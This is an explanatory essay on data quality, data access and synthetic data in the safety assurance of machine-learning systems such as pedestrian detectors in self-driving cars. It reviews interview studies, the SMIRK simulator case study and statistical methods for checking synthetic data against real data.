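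### Faults that surface years later

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 people who build machine-learning systems for uses such as cancer diagnosis, landslide detection and road safety. The researchers, all from Google, held the interviews by video or phone between May and July 2020. The participants were based in, or worked mainly on projects in, India (23), the US (16), and East and West Africa (14).

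The study describes "data cascades", in which an early problem with data sets off a series of later ones. For example, developers trained models to detect eye disease on clean images, and the models failed in use when there were specks of dust on the pictures. The researchers identified four main causes:

| Cause | People who reported it | Example or result |
|---|---|---|
| The real world is messier or less stable than the training data | 29 | Bad weather moves a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
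| The developers don't know enough about the field | 23 | A model predicts where poachers will strike, but most past attacks are missing from its data |
| The people who supply the data have different incentives from the developers | 17 | The developers switch to another data source or give up the project |
| Organisations document their data poorly | 11 | A team throws away part or all of a dataset |

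Cascades of the first kind took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after deployment. Many participants blamed incentives for the neglect of data work. Work on models leads to publications and jobs, while careful data work is slow, hard to measure and hard to get clients to pay for.

Of the 53 participants, 49 (92%) had experienced at least one cascade. This is the share of people affected, which can be much higher than the share of projects. For example, if each project had a 40% chance of a cascade and each person had worked on five projects, about 92% of people would have seen at least one ($1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$). The 92% also can't be used as a rate of dangerous failures, because the consequences ranged from wasted time to harm to patients.

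### Suppliers that won't explain their models

The engineers in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) had the more basic problem of deciding what data to ask for. The researchers interviewed ten people, two of them academics, about safety-critical machine learning. The five companies in the study work on telecommunications, cars, automated driving, industrial cameras and machine learning for small devices.

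One engineer wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Another had a requirement to collect data in varying weather and asked what that meant. Six of the ten practitioners said they lacked requirements for variety or criteria for completeness. Teams often chose data out of habit, without documenting their reasons. Five practitioners said the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 has since filled part of this gap for cars, but engineers would still have to work out how much of their data should show conditions such as darkness.

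Four interviewees could see only a model's inputs and outputs. One explained that this wasn't his company's choice: "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". A car maker in this position has to argue that a component is safe without knowing how it works, and perhaps without seeing its training data. Heyn and colleagues conclude that protecting intellectual property can prevent engineers from working out how a model might fail, and they recommend avoiding restrictive intellectual property protection.

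Companies often respond by putting a conventional monitor around the model and basing the safety argument on the monitor. One interviewee objected that safety should come from both the model and the monitor. Another said that a monitor used to double-check the model also rejects some correct detections.

### Missing crashes and missing owners

The problems persisted in 2026. Between April and June that year, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson interviewed 16 people from nine organisations, mostly in the car industry, for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026). Participants described teams that each look after one data source, model or check, while nobody is responsible for the whole chain. A fault can therefore pass through several stages that all look correct.

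One engineer works with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. If an annotator puts a lane marking in the wrong place, the automatic checks don't detect it, and there are too many recordings for people to inspect them all. His team trains a model on the labels, runs it over all the data, and rechecks the recordings where the model's output differs most from the labels. Like the similar method of Northcutt and colleagues, this can miss errors that the model has learned.

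A product owner who analyses crashes described data that even his company can't obtain. The most violent crashes destroy the recording equipment, so his team could study 10,000 crashes and still be "lacking the 10% most important crashes", which he said make up 95% of fatal accidents. The percentages are his own estimates, but the mechanism is plausible. Publishing the whole database would not supply the missing crashes.

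Other faults are visible only to someone with access to both the training and the test data. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) examines one of these faults through interviews with ten people in two teams at one car maker. In driving data, the kind of leak that affected SWE-bench Verified can happen when neighbouring frames from the same drive end up in both the training and the test data. Researchers have found subtle leakage even in public driving datasets, but only the company and the people it admits can check a private one.

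### Why car companies keep crash data to themselves

Companies that develop self-driving cars rarely publish recordings of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve people who work with such data. Six worked in the traditional car industry and six in specialised self-driving technology, and three had academic affiliations. The interviews took place by video in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes. Two researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

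The participants rely almost entirely on data from their own companies. They can instruct cars remotely to record a particular situation, such as overtaking in a tunnel, or look up the moments when a safety driver reported a problem. They can also create variations of a known dangerous event. None reported using outside recordings of dangerous events to design their cars. They used public datasets mainly for training staff, comparing algorithms and gaining visibility for their work.

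All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing data. One described self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area that "collect the same data over and over". They also considered privacy manageable, since most already blurred faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be an "excuse". That is a strong conclusion to draw from interviews with engineers and researchers, because a company's lawyers or the people in the recordings might see the risk differently. However, car industry participants in Gopinath and colleagues' 2026 interviews also gave privacy law a lower priority than accurate sensors and representative data.

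The first barrier to sharing data that Sandhaus and colleagues identify is that a dataset contains costly knowledge about how a company builds its cars. They distinguish four kinds of such knowledge, and the last column of the table describes why an assessor might want it.

| What an outsider could learn | Example from the interviews | Use to an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| How the company defines a dangerous event | One team searches for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist often ends up there after a collision | To find dangerous events that the definition leaves out |
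| How its sensors and models work | Recordings may come from prototypes that the company hasn't announced | To check that the data matches the car on sale |
| Where its models fail | Engineers add training images of the scenes that a model got wrong | To test whether the model still fails there |
| Who may be liable | Drivers were using their phones or breaking the law | To separate driver errors from system errors |

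The third row shows the conflict most clearly. Suppose a company publishes its training data, which includes 40,000 pictures of people in wheelchairs, far more than their share of pedestrians would suggest. A competitor, or a lawyer for an injured wheelchair user, could guess that an earlier model had trouble with wheelchairs. An assessor would have a better reason to want this information, but the company can't publish the pictures for the assessor without also showing them to the competitor and the lawyer.

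The second barrier is that participants regarded safety knowledge as private property that gives their company an advantage. Almost all believed their own company was ahead in some area, such as labelling or choosing what to record. The data is also expensive, and one participant's company employed 600 to 700 people in the US to label it. Finding the dangerous moments takes further work, because no simple search returns the 20 situations a car handles worst.

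Suppose ten competing companies each have 1,000 recordings of a rare event. If they all share, each has 10,000. If one withholds its own recordings but still receives everyone else's, it has 10,000 and its rivals have only 9,000. Each company therefore has a commercial reason to withhold its data, even though all of them would be better off if everyone shared than if no one did. Giving access only to contributors would remove this advantage, but companies would still fear exposing prototypes or failures.

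Sandhaus and colleagues mention Volvo, which gave up its patent on an early safety belt, as an example of a company that shared knowledge for everyone's benefit. But a seat belt design contains no record of Volvo's own crashes, so giving it away was less risky than publishing crash data would be.

The study's main conclusion is that researchers have concentrated on tools for sharing data, when the greater obstacle is the lack of a reason to share it. The interviews support this as an account of how the participants think, but nobody in the study tested whether a competitor could reconstruct a sensor or model from a dataset.

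### What interviews leave uncertain

Interviews are better at finding reasons than at counting how many people share them. All twelve participants in the crash-data study saw benefits in sharing. Even if they had been a random sample, the calculation for a test without failures gives

$$1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 22\%$$

as the upper limit on the share of people in the industry who don't see any. They weren't a random sample, because the researchers had to recruit through personal contacts. Sandhaus and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more open than their colleagues about company practices, and that the study presents a Western view. The interviews also took place in a difficult year for the industry, with layoffs at Waymo and the closure of another company, Argo AI, still recent.

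The participants also described their own work, and nobody observed them doing it. Sambasivan and colleagues had planned to, but couldn't travel during the pandemic. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU about data quality and regulation, and also asked what they would do in short scenarios. Someone who sincerely says they would stop a release because of bad labels may act differently a week before the deadline.

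Heyn's and Gopinath's teams both describe a broken link between requirements, data and behaviour. Their agreement makes the finding more credible if the samples are separate, but the two studies may have drawn on some of the same companies. Both teams include researchers from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg who recruited through professional or company contacts. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, whose 20 experts came from 11 organisations in the UK and two other European countries, states that its results can't be generalised statistically.

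### What the law lets organisations withhold

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions on a form with basic facts and a written description. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has also required reports of certain crashes nationwide. The order has let companies ask NHTSA to keep three items from the public: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written description of the crash. Without these items, outsiders can't tell whether two crashes involved the same software, or whether a car crashed in conditions its safety case was supposed to cover.

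According to Sandhaus and colleagues, even the most comprehensive public datasets on such crashes lack the speed at impact and a detailed record of the car's movements. New European cars with higher levels of automation must carry event data recorders, but these don't record the place, path or context. Crash reports therefore help regulators count collisions and decide what to investigate, but outsiders can't use them to examine training data.

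A health record may mention a pregnancy, an addiction or a mental illness, and a patient who expects it to leak may avoid treatment or lie to the doctor. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data except on specific grounds, such as explicit consent or scientific research with safeguards.

In the US, a hospital can release records without consent if it removes 18 kinds of identifying detail, including names, most of the postcode, and every date except the year. Without dates, researchers can't check whether a sepsis alert came before or after the doctor ordered antibiotics, unless the hospital converts the dates into intervals. Hospitals can also share records that still contain dates under an agreement that limits who may use them and for what.

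People can also ask a company to delete their data under the GDPR. A participant in the study by Gopinath and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't remove the data's influence on a trained model. If a company fits a line through a set of points and then deletes one, the old line still reflects the deleted point. Investigators can no longer inspect a deleted record, even though it may still affect how the model behaves.

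**Defence data.** Governments classify information whose release could damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a work-related reason can see it. Pictures from a military drone could show an enemy how far the camera can see, where the drone has flown and which vehicles it can recognise. A training dataset could easily be classified even when none of its items is, because US rules allow a collection to be classified if the items together reveal something that they don't reveal alone.

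Unlike a car maker, a defence contractor can't choose to publish its data if the data is classified. Assessors with clearance can examine the data but can't show it to anyone without clearance, so the public has to trust their conclusion. None of the four main interview studies lists a defence project among its participants' work, so they provide no evidence about how well such assessments work.

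### What an assessor needs to see

An assessor doesn't necessarily need public data, but does need some form of access. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists five kinds of information that independent assessors need:

- the requirements that define what the system is for and where its limits are
- its inputs, such as training data, and its outputs
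- the algorithm and the model's parameters
- the arrangements for monitoring the system and changing it after release
- documents that describe how the company manages it

Depending on the service, an assessor may need anything from the relevant documents to full access to the inner workings. An assessor with only the documents can check that a company has a rule about labelling children, but needs the images and labels to find out whether the annotators followed it.

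Assessors told the government that they often struggle to get this information. DSIT gives several reasons. Companies worry about commercial secrets, put delivery first or don't realise how risky their systems are. Some don't know what an assessor needs and fear that handing over too much could create security and privacy risks. Others have never recorded the information in a usable form. This last problem would remain even if a company were willing to share everything, and it matches the lost records and missing owners described in the interviews.

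The roadmap gives assessors no right of access. It promises a consortium to identify what information they need and explore how the government could encourage good practice. It also suggests technical solutions, transparency standards and guidelines for sharing. BCS, the professional body for computing, now chairs the consortium, according to *One year on* (2026), an event page from techUK, the technology industry's trade association. A company can still refuse an assessor's request unless a contract, regulator or court requires it to agree.

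### Access without publication

In a **secure research environment**, the owner keeps the data on a protected computer, and the assessor sends a program to run there. The program might count the children in each height range or run a detector on every image. Somebody checks the results for private information before the assessor receives them. OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on patient records, works this way. Researchers write their programs using dummy data and never handle the real records directly. DSIT mentions a similar pilot for evaluating AI models, by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

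An assessor can use such an environment to measure gaps, duplicates and error rates, and can recheck labels if the owner lets people view the images. Confirming that the company used these files for training is harder. If the company records a checksum of the dataset when it trains the model, the assessor can later check that the files haven't changed, but a matching checksum doesn't prove that the company trained the model on them.

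Privacy rules can also hide the rare cases that matter most. Many environments suppress small counts, for example by replacing every number below ten with "fewer than ten". Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 patients with sepsis. If it misses none, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.3%. If it misses nine, the estimated rate is 0.9%. The assessor would see "fewer than ten" in both cases.

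Sandhaus and colleagues contrast the car industry with aviation, which has reporting systems with standard formats, clear rules and no punishment for reporting. The US Federal Aviation Administration's ASIAS programme has pooled flight data and voluntary safety reports from airlines since 2007. The non-profit MITRE manages the data, and each airline can compare its own results with the whole group's without seeing another airline's records.

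The pool includes routine flights as well as incidents, so analysts can calculate how often a problem occurs, which they can't do from accident reports alone. For example, they could divide the number of unstable landing approaches by the total number of approaches. An outside assessor who sees only the combined figures can't check a particular airline or an individual record. Data from self-driving cars would also be harder to pool, because each car company has its own sensors, labels and definition of a dangerous event, whereas many airlines fly the same types of aircraft.

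A company can give a university limited data for a specific purpose. Several participants in the crash-data interviews said they would be more willing to do this than to share data widely, because it would help their reputation and expose less to competitors. The university's researchers can examine the raw recordings and question the company about them, but everyone else has to rely on the researchers' report. The company may also have chosen which recordings to hand over.

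Sandhaus and colleagues want universities to refuse any agreement that doesn't require publishing enough data for others to repeat the work. This would make the results easier to check, but it could drive away companies that agreed because their data would stay private. As a compromise, the university could publish its method and results and let a second team repeat the analysis under the same restrictions.

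**Federated learning.** This method lets several companies train one model without exchanging their data. A coordinator sends each company the same network, and each trains its copy on its own data and returns the adjusted numbers. The coordinator averages them and starts another round. If company $k$ has $n_k$ examples and returns the numbers $w_k$, the usual average is

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k$$

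One participant in the crash-data study said that his company was working on this and that similar methods had improved medical algorithms by 30 to 40%, though he didn't name a study. An assessor can test the finished model but can't inspect the examples used to train it. If one company has labelled its road workers as objects, the error affects the average, and neither the coordinator nor the other companies can see the labels that caused it. Someone could also infer some information about the training data from the returned numbers, so companies may need further protection.

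An assessor could use the same arrangement for testing. Suppose ten companies each have 3,000 independent recordings of children stepping into the road. The assessor could send one detector to all ten and ask each company only how many children the detector missed. Their 30,000 recordings would be enough to support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 if the detector missed none and the recordings matched the conditions in which it would be used. The detector's maker would have to let its rivals run it, perhaps inside a secure environment. The assessor would also have to trust ten sets of labels, or get permission to recheck a random sample from each.

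## What studies on synthetic data can conclude

Researchers who can't get a company's recordings can generate their own data. The team behind SMIRK, a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, generated images in a simulator. Their material is public, so outsiders can check which conclusions the images support.

### Turning requirements into images

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 requirements for the data and grouped them under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, the same four criteria as in AMLAS. To be complete, for example, the images had to show pedestrians from every angle, at distances of 10 to 100 metres, and at every speed from standing still to running at 15 km/h.

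A script then moved each human figure through the same scenarios. The figure crosses the road from the left at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances from the car, then does the same from the right. It also moves towards the car and away from it, at four speeds and in seven positions across the road. That makes

$$2(4 \times 7 \times 10) + 2(4 \times 7) = 616$$

scenarios per figure. The simulator records ten images a second from a stationary car.

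A published script makes gaps in synthetic data easy to find. The figures move at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, but the requirement also includes stationary figures. This gap may not matter much, because the car braked in all three tests of the complete system with a stationary pedestrian.

Images without pedestrians were harder to specify. Real streets contain dustbins, dogs and road signs, but nothing appears in the simulator unless the script adds it. About 2% of the development images contain no pedestrian, and most of these show an empty road. The team found that it had to include some cylinders, which appear in 0.23% of the images, before the detector could learn to tell pedestrians from simple shapes. Borg and colleagues still consider it an open question how to specify such examples for a simulator.

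### Evidence for the four criteria

The team reviewed the script and a sample of its output to show that the images were relevant. It relied on the simulator's own outlines to show accuracy, and again checked a sample. The argument for accuracy is strong because the outlines come from where the simulator drew each pedestrian, which avoids the mistakes human annotators make.

To check whether the data were complete, the team plotted the distances, positions, box shapes and colours in the images. Such plots can show that distant pedestrians or dark images are missing, but they cover only the features that somebody thought to plot. The team took the variety of box shapes as evidence that the data covered the required range of paces, and so overlooked the missing stationary figures.

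To check the balance of the human figures, Borg and colleagues compared them with Swedish statistics. They aimed for roughly the mix of people who die in pedestrian accidents, then increased the share of women to reduce possible gender bias. The last column of the table shows the number of figures in the training data.

| Group | Swedish population | Fatal accidents | All SMIRK figures | Training data |
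|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 12% | 12.5% (1 of 8) | 0 of 3 |
| Men | 39% | 57% | 50% (4 of 8) | 2 of 3 |
| Women | 38% | 31% | 37.5% (3 of 8) | 1 of 3 |

The comparison with the accident statistics covers the training and test data together. The complete dataset has almost the same share of young people as those statistics, but the training data contains none. Checking whether a detector learned from a balanced set of examples therefore requires looking at the training data separately.

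### What the component missed

The final verification used 208,884 images of a woman in business clothes, a boy, a construction worker and some simple shapes. It tested the detector alone and with the second network. That network compresses the part of the image inside the detector's box, tries to rebuild it, and rejects the object as unfamiliar if the result differs too much from the original.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the second network |
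|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The second network rejected all the simple shapes and brought the false positives below the limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements. However, their written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-image runs. The component's rate was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit used in the results table but not the written 1% limit.

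The second network also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 images to 2,927. The published results for each figure, at all distances, show who they were:

| Figure | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. He and the woman went through the same scenarios, so each should appear in about half of the roughly 61,300 images that show a pedestrian other than the boy within 50 metres. On that basis, the component misses the worker in about 8.5% of images at that range, more than the 7% it is allowed to miss overall. Borg and colleagues don't report this figure. They examined the boy separately, as the most troublesome case, and found that the component met the limits for him.

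The training data is the likely explanation, since the second network was trained on three people in casual or business clothes and none dressed for road work. SMIRK also keeps ignoring an object once the network has rejected it, so a single rejection could prevent the car from braking at all. This didn't happen in the four full-system tests with the worker.

Training the component only on adults did less damage. It still found the boy in 99.4% of the images in which he was within 80 metres. In most of the images where it missed him, he was farther away and covered only a few pixels. But one boy in jeans and a sweatshirt can't represent all children.

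Another problem was that the second network couldn't reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, which Borg and colleagues attribute to the small number of close-up training images. They switched the network off for objects less than 10 metres away.

In the full-system tests, the car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before one collision and hardly slowed before the other. The car never braked for a simple shape. The team repeated the scenarios with every number in them randomly changed by up to 10%, and SMIRK passed those tests too.

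### A safety case for a simulator

An AMLAS safety case must include an argument that the test platform represents the platform on which the component will operate. SMIRK meets this condition easily because it operates in the simulator that produced its test images. For a real car, showing this would be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

Borg and colleagues say they haven't systematically analysed how their safety case would apply to a real vehicle. They expect the requirements to carry over and the parts about data and deployment to change most. They also describe several ways their simulation is simpler than a real road. Apart from moving clouds, the scenery hardly varies. All pedestrians produce the same radar signal, and all the simple shapes share a different one, so more realistic signals might have changed the results of the full-system tests.

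In earlier work, members of the team also found that very similar scenarios could produce considerably different results in different simulators. When that happens, at least one simulator must model the road incorrectly. The team recommends testing SMIRK in other simulators and comparing simulated tests with real ones in a controlled environment.

The study shows that engineers can carry out the method and that the published evidence is detailed enough for others to find mistakes. It doesn't estimate how often the component would miss a real pedestrian.

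### Three hundred real scenes

A manufacturer could try to close this gap by checking its simulator against a small amount of real data. Suppose a detector fails in 0.1% of a million simulated scenes. Engineers record 300 randomly chosen real scenes, rebuild each one in the simulator and compare the detector's results. In every pair, the detector either succeeds in both versions or fails in both.

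This looks convincing, but the calculation for a test without failures gives an upper limit of

$$1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

on the share of scenes in which simulator and road disagree. That is ten times the failure rate the simulator is supposed to measure. If the detector fails on the road in all of those scenes and succeeds in the simulator, its real failure rate is

$$0.1\% + 1\% = 1.1\%$$

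The million simulated scenes add nothing to the guarantee. At such a low failure rate, the detector probably succeeded in all 300 real scenes, and that result alone would put an upper limit of 1% on the real failure rate. With 3,000 matching pairs of real and simulated scenes, the possible disagreement between the two falls to 0.1%, but the real failure rate could still be twice the simulated one.

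Simulation is much more useful when failures are common. Suppose the detector fails in 20% of simulated scenes with low sun, and 300 real scenes with low sun all match their simulated versions. The real failure rate is then probably between 19% and 21%. Without the simulator, the same 300 scenes would give a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

Both calculations assume that the 300 scenes are typical of the conditions the claim covers. The engineers also can't use the same scenes both to adjust the simulator and to check its accuracy.

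### Where a simulator is better than the road

Researchers can't ask a child to run in front of a moving car, and recordings of the worst real crashes may not survive. A simulator can produce as many of these scenes as they need. SMIRK's script moved a simulated boy onto or along the road 616 times.

Exact labels allow measurements that would be difficult with hand-drawn boxes. Within 80 metres, the detector's estimate of a pedestrian's position was typically wrong by one centimetre, which could easily be less than an annotator's own error.

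Simulated tests are also repeatable, so the team can run the same scenarios again after retraining the detector. If the car now hits a pedestrian it used to avoid, the retraining is almost certainly the cause, because the weather, the lighting and the pedestrian's path are the same.

Finally, simulators are good at finding weaknesses, and a serious weakness is cheap to follow up. If SMIRK's makers wanted to know whether a real detector had trouble with work clothes, they could put a dummy in a reflective jacket on a test track. If the detector missed 20% of such cases, the chance of seeing at least one miss in 14 independent trials would be

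$$1 - 0.8^{14} \approx 96\%$$

Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians takes about 30,000 trials. Using a simulator to decide where to look for failures can therefore save a lot of real-world testing, even if the simulated failure rates are only approximately right.

### Synthetic copies of private data

Some synthetic data comes from a generative model trained to imitate real records, rather than from a hand-built simulator. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines three uses of such data: sharing private data, adding to training data, and improving statistical estimates. The paper doesn't cover simulators for testing a model, so its conclusions don't apply directly to SMIRK, but checking the data against reality is a similar problem in both cases.

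In the first use, a hospital trains a generative model on its patient records and gives outsiders artificial patients instead. If $S$ is the real dataset and $\tilde{S}$ the synthetic one, the outsiders need

$$f(S) \approx f(\tilde{S})$$

for every analysis $f$ they want to run. The hospital also needs to prevent anyone from working out whether a particular person was in the real data.

A synthetic dataset that answers every question accurately can't protect privacy, even though every patient in it is artificial. Someone who gets sufficiently accurate answers to enough simple questions can reconstruct most of the private records, and the number of questions needed grows only in proportion to the number of people.

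Synthetic data can work if a hospital knows in advance which few analyses matter. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau added controlled noise and preserved selected statistics, such as the population counts used to draw electoral districts. Synthetic data is much less suitable for the European Health Data Space, because researchers will use its data for many purposes that nobody can list beforehand.

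Before sharing synthetic data, a hospital can check that some analyses give similar results on the real and synthetic records, but this doesn't guarantee that other analyses will match. For example, the synthetic records could preserve the links between age and sepsis and between sepsis and antibiotics but get the order of events wrong, which would lead an assessor to a false conclusion about whether alerts came before treatment. If the hospital knew exactly what the assessor wanted to calculate, it could run the analysis on the real data itself and send the result.

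An assessor who checks a synthetic copy for faults may find an error rate quite different from that in the original data, because the generative model may smooth out rare labelling mistakes or introduce new ones.

### When the missing data is needed for the check

In the second use, developers add synthetic examples to their training data. This succeeds if the new model has a lower error than the old one on the population where it will operate. Kulynych and colleagues write this as

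$$L_Q(\theta_{\text{aug}}) < L_Q(\theta_{\text{base}})$$

where $Q$ is that population, $\theta_{\text{base}}$ the original model and $\theta_{\text{aug}}$ the model trained with the additional data.

The synthetic examples must add relevant information that the original data lacks. A generator trained only on SMIRK's three adults cannot learn what a child looks like. Kulynych and colleagues cite studies in which generators trained on the original data alone did at most slightly better than simple methods such as copying rare examples. They also cite Kapania and colleagues (2025), who warn that synthetic data meant to represent minority groups may produce "caricatures" of them.

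Synthetic data can help when the generator has learned from outside data. In one study, researchers improved medical image classifiers with a generator that had learned from other image collections, including unlabelled images from the places where the classifiers would be used. The classifiers became more consistent across patient groups and worked better at new sites.

Developers need labelled real examples from the target population to confirm such an improvement, but they often turn to synthetic data because they lack these examples. Kulynych and colleagues call this a "circular dependency". Even if a hospital sees better results when it tests the new model on its own patients, the model may perform worse at another hospital.

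Even when there is too little real data to train a model, there may be enough to test one, because testing often takes less data than training. A team might have a few hundred real examples of a rare condition but need thousands for training. It can train on synthetic examples and test on the real ones. With no real examples, it can't tell whether the synthetic data helped or did harm.

The third use is statistical estimation. Some researchers have proposed adding artificial patients to clinical trials that recruited too few real ones. Suppose a trial has 100 patients and the researchers generate another 1,000 from them. If they apply a standard formula to all 1,100 as if they were real, the calculated margin of error is about 3.3 times smaller, even though they have observed no more patients.

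More careful methods use the real observations to correct the synthetic ones. One of them, prediction-powered inference, starts with many predictions and adjusts them by the average error on a smaller set of real cases. The same idea works for paired scenes. If $s_j$ is 1 when the detector fails in simulated scene $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the real and simulated results for pair $i$, the estimate of the real failure rate is

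$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - s_i)$$

Suppose the detector fails in 20% of a very large number of simulated scenes. In 300 pairs of real and simulated scenes, it fails only in the real scene in nine pairs and only in the simulated scene in three. The correction is $(9-3)/300 = 2\%$, so the estimate is 22%, with a margin of error of just over two percentage points. Using the real scenes alone would give a margin of nearly five points. Kulynych and colleagues caution that such methods exist only for certain kinds of estimates, and that poor synthetic data may not improve the estimate.

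### Testing a synthetic dataset with few real examples

Since real examples are scarce, it would help to know how few are enough. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, present a method for deciding whether a synthetic dataset improves a model. It works like this:

1. Train one model on the real data and another on the real and synthetic data together.
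2. Run both on a batch of new real examples. For each example, subtract the second model's loss from the first's, so that a positive difference favours the synthetic data.
3. Give each difference a random plus or minus sign, calculate the new average, and compare it with the original average. Repeat this many times.
4. Keep score as in a bet, starting with a stake of 1. The stake normally grows when a random average is lower than the original and shrinks when it isn't.
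5. If the stake falls to a half, move on to a larger batch of new examples and keep the remaining stake. If the stake reaches 10, conclude that the synthetic data is useful.

Assigning random signs to the differences shows how often chance alone would produce such a favourable result. Suppose four examples give differences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, which total 0.8. Two of the 16 ways to assign the signs give a total of at least 0.8. Chance would therefore produce a result this good 12.5% of the time, so four examples aren't enough to be confident.

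Under the method's assumptions, requiring a stake of 10 limits the chance of wrongly approving a useless dataset to 10%. In one run, the method needed 680 real examples, compared with about 1,410 for a method that tests the average directly and 2,000 for two methods with a fixed sample. The "real" data in that experiment also came from a formula. The other experiments concerned wireless networks and radio maps. Tao and colleagues report that wrong approvals stayed below the target rate.

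The method assumes that the test examples are independent and come from actual use, that synthetic data can't make the model worse on average, and that useless data helps and harms symmetrically. The last two assumptions are hard to accept in safety work. Synthetic data might slightly improve the result on 99% of images and make it much worse on the remaining 1%, leaving the average unchanged. A first batch of 200 images would then have a 13% chance of containing none of the bad cases ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$). In that event, all 200 results would improve and the synthetic data would pass the test.

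Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetrical version may approve more useless datasets than a direct test of the average would. Even a correct approval applies only to average performance. If 1% of the test images show children, 680 images include about seven with children, far too few to detect that the detector has become worse at finding them.

### Estimating the true error

Developers may also want to test models on synthetic examples. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines a small set of labelled real examples with a generator to estimate how often a finished model is wrong.

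Their algorithm divides all possible inputs into regions, one around each real example. It generates synthetic examples, sorts them into the regions, and keeps those that push a lower limit on the true error as high as possible. It then generates more and repeats the selection. For a large synthetic set, the limit is approximately

$$F_{\text{real}} \ge F_{\text{syn}} - \varepsilon - B$$

Here $F_{\text{syn}}$ is the model's average loss on the selected synthetic examples, and $\varepsilon$ is the average difference in loss between real and synthetic examples in the same region. $B$ allows for the small number of real examples.

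According to Hoang Thanh and colleagues, the method gave more accurate and reliable estimates than existing ones on simulated and tabular data. But the guarantee is much weaker than it may seem from those estimates, because it requires the synthetic examples to fall into each region as often as real ones do. Here too, nobody knows the real frequencies (the operational profile), so the algorithm takes them from the generator, on the assumption that a good generator comes close to reality.

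The formula also limits what the synthetic examples can contribute. If the loss is $s$ on the real example in a region and $u$ on a synthetic one, that synthetic example adds

$$u - |s - u| \le s$$

to the limit before the subtraction of $B$. A region can therefore never add more than the loss on its real example. If a detector is right in all 300 real scenes, the limit stays at zero, however many failures the generator finds nearby.

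The allowance $B$ is large too. With 300 real examples, equally weighted regions, a loss between 0 and 1 and a 5% chance of error for this part of the guarantee, it is

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 300}} \approx 0.07$$

or seven percentage points. If the detector is wrong in 20% of the real scenes, the most the method can guarantee is that the true error is at least about 13%. The detector could be much worse than that.

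A lower limit on the error can show that a detector is too dangerous to use, but a safety case needs an upper limit. Hoang Thanh and colleagues derive an upper limit for unlimited data. It includes the difference between the real and synthetic distributions, which developers would need plenty of real data to measure. The limit also weights each region by how often the generator produces data there.

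### Claims a study can make without real-world data

A study on synthetic data can support conclusions that are testable in the simulator. It can show that a method works in practice, that one version of a detector outperforms another under stated simulated conditions, or that a component fails on a particular image. This failure is real because the component's network would give the same output if a real camera produced the same image. Only real data can show how often real cameras produce such images.

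For SMIRK, the published results support some claims better than others:

| Claim | Support from the simulator results |
|---|---|
| Engineers can build a complete safety case for a learned component | Good, for a very restricted operating domain |
| The component finds at least 93% of simulated pedestrians within 80 m | Good, for the figures in the tests |
| It missed the construction worker because the training data had no work clothes | Plausible, but somebody would have to add such clothes, retrain both networks and repeat the test |
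| A similar component would often miss real road workers | Weak, but a good reason to test it on them |
| It would miss at most 7% of real pedestrians | None |

Borg and colleagues claim to show how to provide sufficient evidence that the learned component is safe within its operating domain. That claim is reasonable if the domain includes the simulator. To make the last claim in the table, they would need test data with real pedestrians, chosen to represent the people who walk along country roads. A 7% limit needs only 42 independent encounters without a miss, so the first real test could be quite small.
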